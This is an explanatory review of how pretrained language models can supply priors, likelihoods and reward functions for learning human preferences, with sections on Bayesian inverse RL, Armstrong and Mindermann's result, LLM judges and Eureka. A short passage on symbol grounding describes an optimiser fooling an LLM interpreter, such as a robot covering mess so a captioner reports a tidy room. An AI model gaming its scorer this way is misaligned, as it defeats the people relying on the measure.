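# Pretrained language models as priors over human preferences and rewards

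## What a prior over rewards is and where a language model can supply it

An agent that acts on someone's behalf, such as a household robot or a shopping assistant, needs some account of what that person wants. In machine learning this is usually a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour so that the agent can pick whatever scores highest. The right rule differs from person to person, and nobody can write it down in full. One response is to give the agent several candidate rules, called reward hypotheses, each with a weight that changes as the person acts. The weights are called the prior before the agent has any evidence about this person, and the posterior afterwards.

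For a long time, whoever built the system supplied the prior. Since 2023, researchers have also taken it from pretrained language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text from an enormous body of human writing. In a lot of that writing, people say what they want or complain about what they got, so it is plausible that the network can guess a stranger's preferences better than a designer can.

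### An agent that is unsure what to value

Dewey (2011) set out the general idea in *Learning What to Value*. His agent has a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single built-in one. It gives each a probability based on everything it has observed so far, then takes the action with the highest expected utility averaged over the pool. An ordinary reinforcement learner instead maximises a reward signal. *Superintelligence 21*, a study guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, illustrates the difference with an owner who sometimes says "friendly". A reinforcement learner does best by getting the owner to say the word as often as possible. A value learner treats the word only as evidence of what the owner values, so it may do things that it expects no praise for. Dewey's scheme works with any prior and does not determine which one to use. The guide leaves the question of "what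 kind of prior over what kind of value functions" such an agent should have as a research project.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a version that a computer can run. Inverse reinforcement learning goes from behaviour back to the reward that would explain it. The answer is rarely unique, even in their toy example, where at least three sensible kinds of reward function explain one and the same behaviour, so they computed a probability distribution over reward functions and not a single best guess. With R for a reward hypothesis and D for the observed behaviour, Bayes' rule gives

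$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(D \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

Here P(R) is the prior. The likelihood P(D | R) is the probability of the observed behaviour if R were the person's reward function. The denominator adds up P(D | R)P(R) over all hypotheses, so that the posterior weights sum to one.

At the cold start, before the new user has made any choices, D is empty and the posterior equals the prior. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Preference Construction*, where a system asks people to compare pairs of options, that a handful of answers barely moves the posterior. The likelihood outweighs the prior only as answers accumulate.

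The likelihood needs a theory of how people choose. The standard one is the logit choice model, in which people mostly pick the better option and sometimes don't. If option j has utility U_j, then

$$P(\text{choose } j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_l e^{U_l}}$$

With two options this becomes the Bradley-Terry model, where only the difference in utility matters:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_a - U_b)}}$$

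A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1.39 gives 80%, and 2.2 gives 90%. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood has the same exponential shape, but it replaces U with the long-run value of an action and includes a multiplier for how much the agent trusts the person to choose well. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, also put a prior on that multiplier, because an observer does not know in advance whether someone is careful or careless.

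All of this is a contestable modelling assumption about people. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024) object in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* that real people are biased and short-sighted, and may not be aware of their own reward.

### What designers write down

The simplest hand-made prior is a short list of hypotheses with equal probabilities. When a list is too coarse, designers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features, R = θ·φ, where φ measures things like floor space cleared or objects moved, and θ contains their weights. Each value of θ is then a hypothesis, and the designer has to choose a distribution over θ.

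The default prior over rewards is a Gaussian centred on zero. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses it to infer the reward behind a fine-tuned language model's behaviour, rather than a person's, and describes it as the belief that no feature is more important than any other. Wang and colleagues use a uniform distribution "for simplicity". Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the designer has no idea what the reward is, a Gaussian or Laplacian when most states have negligible reward, and a two-peaked Beta distribution when a task has a few goal states and many worthless ones.

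Although uninformed, these priors favour options with extreme attributes. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) used the zero-centred Gaussian as a baseline on seven datasets of human choices, and on two of them it did worse than guessing. It predicted 25.8% of choices correctly for Swiss intercity travel, where guessing gets 35%, and 21.6% for trips in London, where guessing gets 25%. When weights are drawn at random, an option with extreme attributes (very cheap and very slow, say) ranks first or last in a disproportionate share of draws, while middling options hardly ever rank first. Averaging over the draws therefore gives the extreme options too much probability, because people often pick something in the middle.

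A designer who knows the task can do better. For a set of adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir reasoned that similar situations usually have similar rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, it no longer matters whether a door is locked. They used a formula from the physics of magnets to favour similar rewards in neighbouring situations, but they had to work out this knowledge of the games and find the mathematics to express it. The hope is that a language-model prior, a prior whose hypotheses, weights or numbers come from a pretrained language model, can supply such knowledge without that manual work for every new task.

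A hypothesis that the designer leaves out has a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no amount of data can raise that probability. Statisticians therefore advise against assigning zero to anything short of a logical contradiction, but that advice is hard to follow for a hypothesis nobody thought of. Ma and colleagues call it unreasonable to expect designers to foresee every goal in every environment. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) models how people infer one another's goals when the set of possible goals is large or even infinite.

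### A tidying robot

Take a robot that tidies a living room, with three hypotheses about its owner. "Clear space" means that the owner wants surfaces empty. "Keep keepsakes" means that the clutter should go and the sentimental objects should stay. "Disturb nothing" means that things should remain where they are. A language model weights these 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A designer has thought only of the first and the third, and gives them 0.5 each. (All the numbers in this example are made up.)

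The robot throws away an old concert ticket, and the owner takes it back out of the bin. Suppose the probability that the owner would retrieve the ticket is 0.1 if they want clear space, 0.8 if they want to save keepsakes, and 0.6 if they want nothing disturbed.

| | Clear space | Keep keepsakes | Disturb nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Language model's prior | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
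| Prior × likelihood (sum 0.29) | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Posterior | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Designer's prior | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Prior × likelihood (sum 0.35) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Posterior | 0.14 | 0 | 0.86 |

The language model's prior was poor for this owner because it put most of its weight on the hypothesis that fits the evidence worst. The robot's first act was a mistake, though a reversible one, since the item could be taken back out of the bin. But "keep keepsakes" was on the model's list, and a single observation raised its probability from 0.2 to 0.55. With the designer's list, the same event would instead be strong evidence that the owner wants nothing moved.

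Now the robot bins an empty crisp packet, and the owner leaves it there. Suppose this has probability 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 under the three rewards. The language model's weights become 0.27, 0.62 and 0.10, and the designer's become 0.27, 0 and 0.73. More events of both kinds, tickets rescued and packets left alone, make the designer's robot more confident in the wrong reward instead of exposing the fault in the designer's list. After five such pairs it puts over 99% on "disturb nothing", and it stops tidying for someone who wanted the packets gone. If the designer had given "keep keepsakes" a weight of even one in a million, it would have overtaken "disturb nothing" within a dozen pairs.

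A similar problem occurs with physical robots. Dragan (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describes a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther away from her, when none of the robot's hypotheses covers distance from her. The push then changes the robot's objective in a way she did not intend. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains the general problem, which is that the learner treats human input as evidence about which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. Keeping a full probability distribution does not prevent this, because the distribution covers only the hypotheses on the list. Dragan proposes that the robot estimate how relevant a correction is to its hypotheses and learn little from corrections that fit none of them. In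 a user study this reduced the unintended learning, though it does not tell the robot what the person did want.

### Where the language model comes in

A language model can enter this machinery at several places, and papers that speak of "LLM priors" often mean quite different ones.

- It can write a reward function outright, as program code or as a score for each piece of behaviour. Taken alone, that amounts to one hypothesis with weight one.
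- It can list hypotheses. This is how "keep keepsakes" might get into the robot at all.
- It can weight hypotheses that somebody has already listed, as with the 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 above.
- It can name features, the entries of φ. "Sentimental value" is a feature that the designer's robot lacks.
- It can state numbers. Arcanjo and colleagues ask a language model how many Swiss francs a given traveller would pay to save an hour, and convert the answer into the centre of a bell curve over θ.
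- It can simulate choices. The language model answers made-up comparisons in the role of a user, a second learner trains on the answers, and the prior then sits implicitly in whatever that learner has become.

A language model can supply a missing hypothesis only by listing hypotheses, naming features or writing new rewards. If it supplies only weights or numbers, it redistributes probability within a set that someone else has fixed and can't add what that set lacks. A language model's own list may be longer and broader than a designer's, but it is still finite, and any hypothesis missing from it still has weight zero.

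Language models can also supply the likelihood. Ma and colleagues prompt a model to role-play a person with a particular goal, and use the probability it gives to the user's actual words as the likelihood. This replaces the logit model but does not change the prior.

### Priors over actions and over texts

A prior over rewards is also different from a prior over actions, and the formulas look so alike that the two are easy to confuse. Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, let a language model propose a handful of plausible next moves in text-based household games. A learned estimate Q of long-run reward then reweights the proposals. As the number of proposals grows, the agent's choice of action a in situation s approaches

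$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto p_{\text{LM}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

where α sets how strongly reward counts against the language model's habits. This is a prior times something like a likelihood, just as in Bayes' rule. But the game fixes the reward, and there is no person whose wishes are in doubt. The language model contributes a sense of which moves are worth trying, which is useful (the number of samples needed fell by over 90% in some offline experiments) and carries no information about what anybody wants. Zero weight does its damage here too: the agent cannot choose a move that is not among the proposals.

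Chatbot training contains a prior over texts by the same algebra. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a language model towards answers that people rate highly, the objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Bou and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbb{E}[R(o)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where o is an answer, π is the model in training, and KL measures how far its distribution over answers has moved from that of the reference model. The reference model acts as a prior over what to write. The preferences are all in R.

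When someone takes the ticket back out of the bin, what the tidying robot learns depends on which kind of prior it has. If it has only a prior over actions ("people generally throw old tickets away"), the correction applies to that action in that situation. If it has a prior over rewards, the same correction raises the weight of "keep keepsakes", which also raises the estimated value of leaving the postcards and the baby shoes where they are.

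### Calibration and log-loss

Nobody observes a person's reward function, so researchers compare a language-model prior with a designer's by scoring the choices that each predicts. The crudest score is accuracy, the share of cases in which the person chose the option with the highest predicted probability. Accuracy ignores how confident each prediction was, which matters when an agent has to decide whether to act or ask.

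A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the predictions it makes at 70% come true. Log-loss measures calibration and informativeness together. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened, and lower is better. Suppose a predictor picks the right one of two options seven times out of ten. If it gave its pick 70% each time, its log-loss is 0.61. If it gave its pick 90%, its log-loss rises to 0.76, because each of the three misses adds 2.30 to the sum being averaged. Giving each option 50%, like a coin toss, scores ln 2, or 0.693, which is better than the overconfident predictor's score even though that predictor is right more often than a coin.

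Arcanjo and colleagues tested AutoElicit, an earlier method for drawing priors from a language model, on choices between pairs of credit cards. It predicted 66.1% of the choices correctly, against 51.0% for a zero-centred Gaussian prior, but its log-loss was worse, at 0.758 against 0.693.

The two tidying robots can be scored in the same way, because the denominator in Bayes' rule is the predicted probability of the observation. Before the owner reached into the bin, the language model's prior gave that event a probability of 0.29 and the designer's gave it 0.35. The designer's list, which is missing a hypothesis, therefore has the lower loss on the first observation, at 1.05 against 1.24. For the crisp packet, the updated predictions are 0.80 for the language model and 0.47 for the designer, which brings their average losses over both events to 0.73 and 0.90. One early choice can easily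 favour the worse set of hypotheses, and assessing the calibration of either prior requires choices from many different owners.

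## Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences, and what a language model might add

The tidying robot could learn from its owner taking the concert ticket back out of the bin only because it already had a likelihood for that action under each possible reward. Those likelihoods assumed that people mostly act in line with what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that no amount of watching people can establish such an assumption, and argued that favouring simple explanations can't either. In a short 2023 post, *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, Armstrong proposed that a language model could supply the assumption.

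### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The reward function R is what the person wants. The planner p is whatever turns wants into conduct, including all the person's skill, laziness and bias. Feeding R to p gives the policy π, a complete rule for what the person does in every situation:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the policy π. Even if the observer knows π perfectly, as the proof assumes, every reward function R is still consistent with it, because a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π would produce π from any R.

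That planner is a bit of a cheat. A more troubling one comes from flipping signs. Let −p be the planner that takes a reward, reverses it, and then plans as p would, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

If p is rational, −p is anti-rational, meaning it reliably picks the worst action for its reward. An owner who loves keepsakes and acts rationally therefore behaves exactly like an owner who hates keepsakes and acts anti-rationally. A robot that accepted the second explanation would throw out the baby shoes and treat any protest as another mistake.

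The ambiguity Ramachandran and Amir describe, where several rewards explain one behaviour, is milder. If a person plans perfectly, watching them in enough different environments removes most of it. If we don't know how the person plans, more environments may not help, because the two owners above behave alike in all of them. Acting cautiously doesn't help much either. Whatever the agent does, there is some reward function under which its regret (the reward it loses compared with the best policy) is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

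In the terms of Bayes' rule, the trouble is in the likelihood:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

The probability of a reward given a person's behaviour is undefined without a prior P(p) over planners. The logit choice model supplies one by putting all the weight on a single planner, which is mostly rational but makes random mistakes. This works less well for people who repeatedly make the same mistake, because an agent learning from their behaviour then treats the mistake as a preference.

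The problem can arise without anyone being anti-rational. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only to one unlikely holding, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She might want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she might want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and take his confidence as a sign that he has her beaten. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this hand, and Alice is rational in either case, given what she believes.

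### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

The backwards owner looks like just the sort of contrived theory that Occam's razor should remove. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. They then look for the shortest planner-reward pairs that produce π, and find some absurd ones among them:

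- The person wants nothing at all (R is zero everywhere) and simply follows π. An agent that accepted this would have no reason to help with anything.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for whichever action π prescribes and 0 for any other, and the planner grabs the highest immediate reward. A helper would then protect the owner's mistakes along with everything else.
- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and fails every time. This is the previous pair with both signs flipped.

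A few lines of code are enough to build any of these absurd pairs from π. No pair that explains the behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest program for π, because running p on R gives π. The absurd pairs are therefore within a small constant of the minimum length. This holds in any reasonable programming language, although the constant depends on the language, and one could contrive a language in which the right pair has a one-character name. According to the paper's analysis, penalising running time as well as length does not make Occam's razor work either.

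The sensible pair of planner and reward, which people would recognise as a fair account of someone's wishes and failings, is probably longer because it has to contain information beyond π. It has to describe every bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine, and a correct planner would have to get the sizes of both effects right. The pair also has to reflect what counts as a bias, but people disagree about this across cultures and sometimes change their own answers when the questions come in a different order.

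This part of the argument is weaker. Critics have replied that a long explanation can still be the shortest one. The laws of physics and the starting state of the universe together contain more information than a list of everything that happens, because they also imply what would have happened otherwise, yet nobody concludes that they take longer to write down. Armstrong and Mindermann state the claim only as a conjecture, and the sign flip does not depend on it. Even if the sensible pair were the shortest of all, its sign-flipped version would be about as short, since a program that minimises a cost is no longer than one that maximises a reward.

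Choosing between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well requires information from another source. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, when behaviour alone could not establish those beliefs. People evidently have such beliefs and share many of them, since they judge each other's motives all the time and often agree.

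### Kasparov and his daughter

The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that the result mattered in practice. He argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose that Garry Kasparov, who won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, had been trying to lose and failed. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but added that when he played chess against his young daughter, he tried to lose to encourage her and sometimes failed. We can't tell the two cases apart from the moves alone. We also need to know about world champions, prize money and small children, which a great deal of human writing is about.

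In his post, Armstrong tests this with two prompts to GPT-3. In one, Kasparov plays Deep Blue for $700,000 and moves his queen to d3, when d4 would have been better. Asked whether he really wants to win, GPT-3 answered that he definitely does, and mentioned the money and the prestige. In the other, he makes the same inferior move against his young daughter, whom he is trying to encourage to play. This time GPT-3 answered that it was hard to be certain, but that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game than about winning.

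Some invented numbers show the effect of context. Suppose Kasparov plays the bad move with probability 0.05 if he is trying to win and 0.3 if he is going easy. In the prize match, a prior of 0.99 that he wants to win falls only to 0.94 after the bad move, while in the game at home a prior of 0.2 falls to 0.04. A language model can supply both the priors and the probabilities of the bad move, which are assumptions about the planner. It gives almost no weight to the hypothesis that Kasparov wants to lose and wins by mistake, because hardly anybody writes about people like that.

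This is a weak test because it has only two prompts, and the one about the daughter contains most of the answer. It mentions that Kasparov was trying to encourage her, which a household robot would have to notice without being told.

The proposal may not get around the theorem, because the training text is itself human behaviour. People write sentences like "he wanted to win", and a language model learns to predict them. Treating those sentences as mostly true accounts of motives is already a normative assumption. I think the proposal survives in a more modest form. The designer still makes one assumption, that people describe each other's motives about right, and the model then supplies thousands of more specific ones that the designer doesn't have to write down.

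One commenter on the post argued that the missing ingredient is extra data, not anything normative. Since natural selection built these agents, the commenter reasoned, their rewards should correlate with reproductive fitness. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a similar idea and objected that it requires human goals to be roughly those of evolution, which they certainly are not.

Another commenter pointed out that sentences of the form "she did X, so she must want Y" are rare in text and often wrong, because goals are harder to put into words than behaviour. It might be better to ask the model what someone with a given goal would do, then use Bayes' rule to infer the goal from what the person did. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) does roughly this, using a language model to propose the hypotheses and the action probabilities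 and ordinary arithmetic to compute the posterior. The result depends on how well the model predicts what people do.

### Words and the things they refer to

Armstrong qualified his own proposal by noting that a language model works on descriptions, and that a good textual grasp of "ensure human flourishing" is of little use if "human" and "flourishing" mean something else in the system. This is the symbol grounding problem, the question of what ties a symbol inside a system to the thing outside it. The same problem arises with Alice. Someone who could read the program in her head might find a variable labelled "probability of winning" and conclude that she was after the money, but that conclusion is justified only if the variable tracks that probability.

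One commenter thought the worry misplaced because a model that learns the statistics of text learns a good deal about the world. "Dogs are mammals", for example, is a more common sentence than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. Armstrong replied that the problem lies in whatever acts on the language model's words. If an optimiser's goal is phrased in words, such as "flourishing", the goal becomes much easier to achieve when the meaning can shift to something less demanding, so the optimiser gains by letting it shift. The commenter answered that this requires the optimiser to control the interpreter, and that a language model which only interprets has no such incentive. Armstrong responded that a separate optimiser could still fool the interpreter.

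The tidying robot shows how that could happen without any scheming. If a language model scores the room from camera captions, throwing a blanket over the mess may produce the caption "a tidy living room" with far less effort than tidying. This can happen even if the model understands "tidy" very well. Using the model only to weight hypotheses beforehand removes this loophole. But "keep keepsakes" still needs a detector to identify keepsakes, and a robot that optimises hard will tend to find the detector's errors.

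### Whose assumptions come out

Another commenter ran Armstrong's prompts on two versions of GPT-3. One, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, gave the same results as in the post. The original davinci, without that training, produced a wide range of creative and useless continuations. So perhaps the normative assumptions came less from humanity's writing than from the people who gave the feedback, following instructions that OpenAI had not published.

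*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgments, providing independent evidence about some fact, and making judgments that carry authority. If annotators only extend the designers' judgments, a prior from a model trained on their feedback is closer to a designer's prior than it looks.

However, davinci's failure doesn't show that it lacked the assumptions. A base model continues text and often doesn't answer questions, so a researcher has to get at its information another way. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used the probability that a model gives to "accept" or "reject" as the next word. They compared 120 pairs, each a base model and a feedback-trained or otherwise tuned model from the same provider, on 10,050 decisions that people had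 made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games. The base model's predictions correlated better with the human decisions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. When both models got identical plain-text prompts, the base model was still the better predictor five times as often as the tuned model.

Tuning did help in simpler settings. The tuned models won the comparisons by about four to one on one-shot games and about two to one on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the opening round of the longer games, before the players had any history. An agent at the cold start is in a similar position, so the result is mildly encouraging for using feedback-trained models as priors and discouraging for using them later on, though the correlations behind it do not measure calibration.

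### How rational the models take people to be

If a language model learns its assumptions from how people describe each other, it should also learn the errors in those descriptions. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested this both for predicting choices from preferences and for inferring preferences from choices.

For the forward direction, language models predicted people's choices in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles, such as a sure $5 or an even chance of $10. Some prompts asked for an immediate answer, and others had the model reason in writing first. The comparison standard was a perfectly rational gambler who always takes the option with the higher expected value (the sum of each payoff times its probability).

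| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with expected value | Mean squared error against people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B, immediate | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3-70B, reasoning | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.163 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, immediate | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.137 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4o, immediate | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.164 |
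| People | | 0.48 | |

When they used reasoning, the models predicted choices close to those of a rational gambler, which real people's choices match only moderately. When GPT-4o was asked to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what the humans had chosen.

The last column matters most for a prior. Reasoning improved the correlation with people for all three models in the table, but for Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 Turbo it made the squared error worse. The reasoned answers hardly varied from one run to the next, so the researchers took a single answer per problem, which amounts to predicting that everybody chooses the same gamble. People split. (GPT-4o's immediate answers were also single runs, which probably explains why it goes the other way.)

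In the inverse direction, the models ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggests that someone likes a particular item. For example, taking one sweet over two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's, which almost exactly matched the ranking from a model that assumes choosers are rational. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation with people's ranking was lower, at 0.87. So the language models interpret behaviour much as people do, and people overestimate each other's rationality.

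An agent with this assumption becomes confident too quickly. Suppose someone picks their preferred option 70% of the time, but the agent believes it is 95%. Starting from even odds, three choices in a row for the same option should make the agent 93% confident that the person prefers it. Instead, the agent will be 99.99% confident and have little reason to ask. However, its mistakes would resemble those a human helper might make, so its owner may find them easier to anticipate and correct.

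Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. Later studies mostly measure models' own choices rather than their predictions of people's choices, but they bear directly on priors built from simulated users. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with a matched group of people on risky choices. Reasoning models were nearly rational and were unaffected by how the options were framed, while conversational models were less rational and slightly more like people. Training for mathematical reasoning seems to be a key factor. Most of the studies of strategic games collected in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) find that models are fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to the game-theoretic solution. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on economic and financial decisions, Bini and colleagues (2026) found that larger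 and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions of preference, but often gave rational answers to questions of belief.

A language model can make human-like choices without weighing price and quality as people do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Some prompts framed the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, and others as a routine replacement. Every model picked the premium version more often under the indulgent framing, as people do. According to the theory they were testing, this happens because a treat makes people care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and framing showed both shifts (this analysis excluded GPT and Gemini because their probabilities were not available).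 In a reward of the form θ·φ, the sensitivities to price and quality are entries of θ, so a prior fitted to these simulated choices could match human choices here and still have the wrong θ for predicting the next purchase.

Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models, one to match what people expect of each other and one to match what they do. An agent that learns from choices would use the second as its likelihood. But even a perfect predictor of choices between gambles would not separate the planner from the reward. Someone who takes a sure $5 over an even chance of $12 may dislike risk, which a helpful agent should respect, or may have misjudged the odds, which it should point out. The choice is the same in both cases, so accuracy and log-loss on choices can't show whether a prior is right about what the person wants.

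## Language models that score behaviour or write reward functions

The most direct way to give an agent a language model's knowledge of people is to have the model supply the reward. The model can score each attempt while the agent learns, or it can write a program once that does the scoring.

### A prompted model as judge

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie et al., 2023) uses GPT-3 to judge an agent's behaviour. The prompt has four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective, a plain-text account of what the agent just did, and a question about whether that behaviour meets the objective. The user writes the objective once, before training, as a description or a few examples. After each attempt, GPT-3 answers yes or no, a small program converts the answer into a reward of 1 or 0, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent to earn more reward.

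They tried this on three tasks. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. The agent was the second player, acting for users with different minimum offers, such as 30% or 60% of the money. In two-player matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt described an objective, such as equal payoffs or the highest total payoff, but gave no examples. In DealOrNoDeal, two players bargain over books, hats and balls for up to 100 steps, and the user wants the agent to negotiate in a certain style, such as stubborn or competitive. The prompt for this task contained three sample negotiations, each with a verdict and a short explanation.

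For every objective, the researchers also wrote a true reward, which they used only for evaluation. In the Ultimatum Game and DealOrNoDeal, they compared GPT-3 with supervised reward learning, in which a separate network learned to predict the reward from the same examples. The matrix games had no examples to learn from, so there they compared GPT-3 with the same model given a prompt that didn't mention the objective.

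| | Rewards correct: comparison | Rewards correct: GPT-3 | Agent correct: comparison | Agent correct: GPT-3 | Agent correct: true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

The matrix-game agents did better than the GPT-3 rewards they learned from, because an agent needs to find only one acceptable outcome, while GPT-3 had to identify all of them.

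It is less clear how much of this success came from a prior. Given ten examples of the Ultimatum Game, the supervised network did about as well as GPT-3. GPT-3 did better than the network when given a single example with an explanation, but without the explanation its accuracy fell by about 32% on average. So a good part of the information came from the user, and GPT-3 interpreted it. That was still very useful, since in DealOrNoDeal the supervised network needed hundreds of extra labelled examples to catch up.

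The 19% in the matrix games is the closest thing in the study to a cold start, since GPT-3 wasn't told what the user wanted. A low figure was inevitable, because one default answer can't suit four objectives. GPT-3 also did worse for most objectives when the researchers shuffled which payoffs went with which moves, which suggests it partly recalled these famous games from its training text.

In a pilot study, ten people each chose a negotiating style and explained three examples of it. They rated the resulting agents 3.72 out of 5 for matching the style, against 1.56 for agents trained with the yes and no labels swapped. Agents trained to do the opposite are a weak baseline, but several participants had invented styles, such as "polite", for which no designer had written a reward.

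### Rewards as code

Asking a language model about every attempt takes a great many queries. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, instead had GPT-4 set up a reward that a motion controller could then optimise on its own. A first prompt expands a request such as "sit down" into a description of the movement, by filling in a template. A second turns the description into code that sets the numbers in

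$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each r_i measures how far the robot is from a target ψ_i, such as a desired torso height. The function n_i turns that gap into a penalty, and w_i is the penalty's weight. GPT-4 chooses the targets and weights, but the designers write the terms r_i and the template for each type of robot.

The system handled 90% of 17 tasks on a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated robot hand. A rival system in which GPT-4 combined ready-made skills handled 50%. Without the template, GPT-4 often rewarded an open drawer but left out any reward for moving the hand to the handle.

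This reward is a weighted sum of designer-written features, as in the first section, and GPT-4 has little basis for some of the numbers it puts into it. For a request to moonwalk, GPT-4 set the torso height to 0.3 metres. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (Zeng, Mu and Shao, 2024) reports that, when asked why, GPT-4 replied that the value was arbitrary and should depend on the robot.

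### How Eureka searches for a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, dropped the templates and the fixed terms. Their system has GPT-4 write whole reward programs and improves them by trial and error:

1. Sampling. GPT-4 receives the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed, and a short description of the task. It writes 16 reward programs independently. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
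2. Training. For each working program, a reinforcement learner trains a policy from scratch in simulation.
3. Selection. A task score F grades the trained policies, and the program behind the best policy survives.
4. Revision. GPT-4 receives the surviving program along with a record of how F and each component of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 revised programs, and the cycle repeats.

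The record in the last step shows GPT-4 which part of a reward to change. If a component hardly moved during training, the learner could not improve it, and GPT-4 is prompted to consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. In one program for a hand that turns an object to a target angle, GPT-4 made the reward for the right angle steeper, capped the reward for keeping the fingertips close, and added a penalty for spinning too fast. When the researchers reduced the record to F alone, the average score on one of their two benchmarks fell by 28.6%.

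Each task gets five runs of five rounds, so the search can go through 400 reward programs before selecting one.

The paper's headline result is that Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the expert rewards on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the headline figure seems to include ties. The expert rewards came with the benchmarks and were written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

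The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to work well with the human rewards, which favoured the humans. But the comparison also favoured Eureka, because it selected its best reward using F, the same measure used to compare the two sides, and the human rewards had not been through the same search against F. I think the result shows that GPT-4 plus a large search is very good at finding rewards that raise a given score, but it is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 can predict what people want.

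### What the task score decides

Formally, Eureka looks for

$$R^* = \arg\max_R F(\mathcal{A}(R))$$

where 𝒜(R) is the policy that comes out of training on R. The designer supplies F, and F already defines success. For a cabinet, F is 1 if the door is open beyond a set distance and 0 otherwise. For a running humanoid, it is the ground gained at each step. Scores like these are easy to state but hard to learn from, because a robot that flails at random may never open the door and so never get any reward. Eureka's programs add intermediate rewards, such as one for moving towards the handle.

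A reward program in Eureka is mostly a training aid rather than a hypothesis about what someone wants. Most of the programs correlated only weakly with the human-written rewards, and a few that correlated negatively still produced much better policies.

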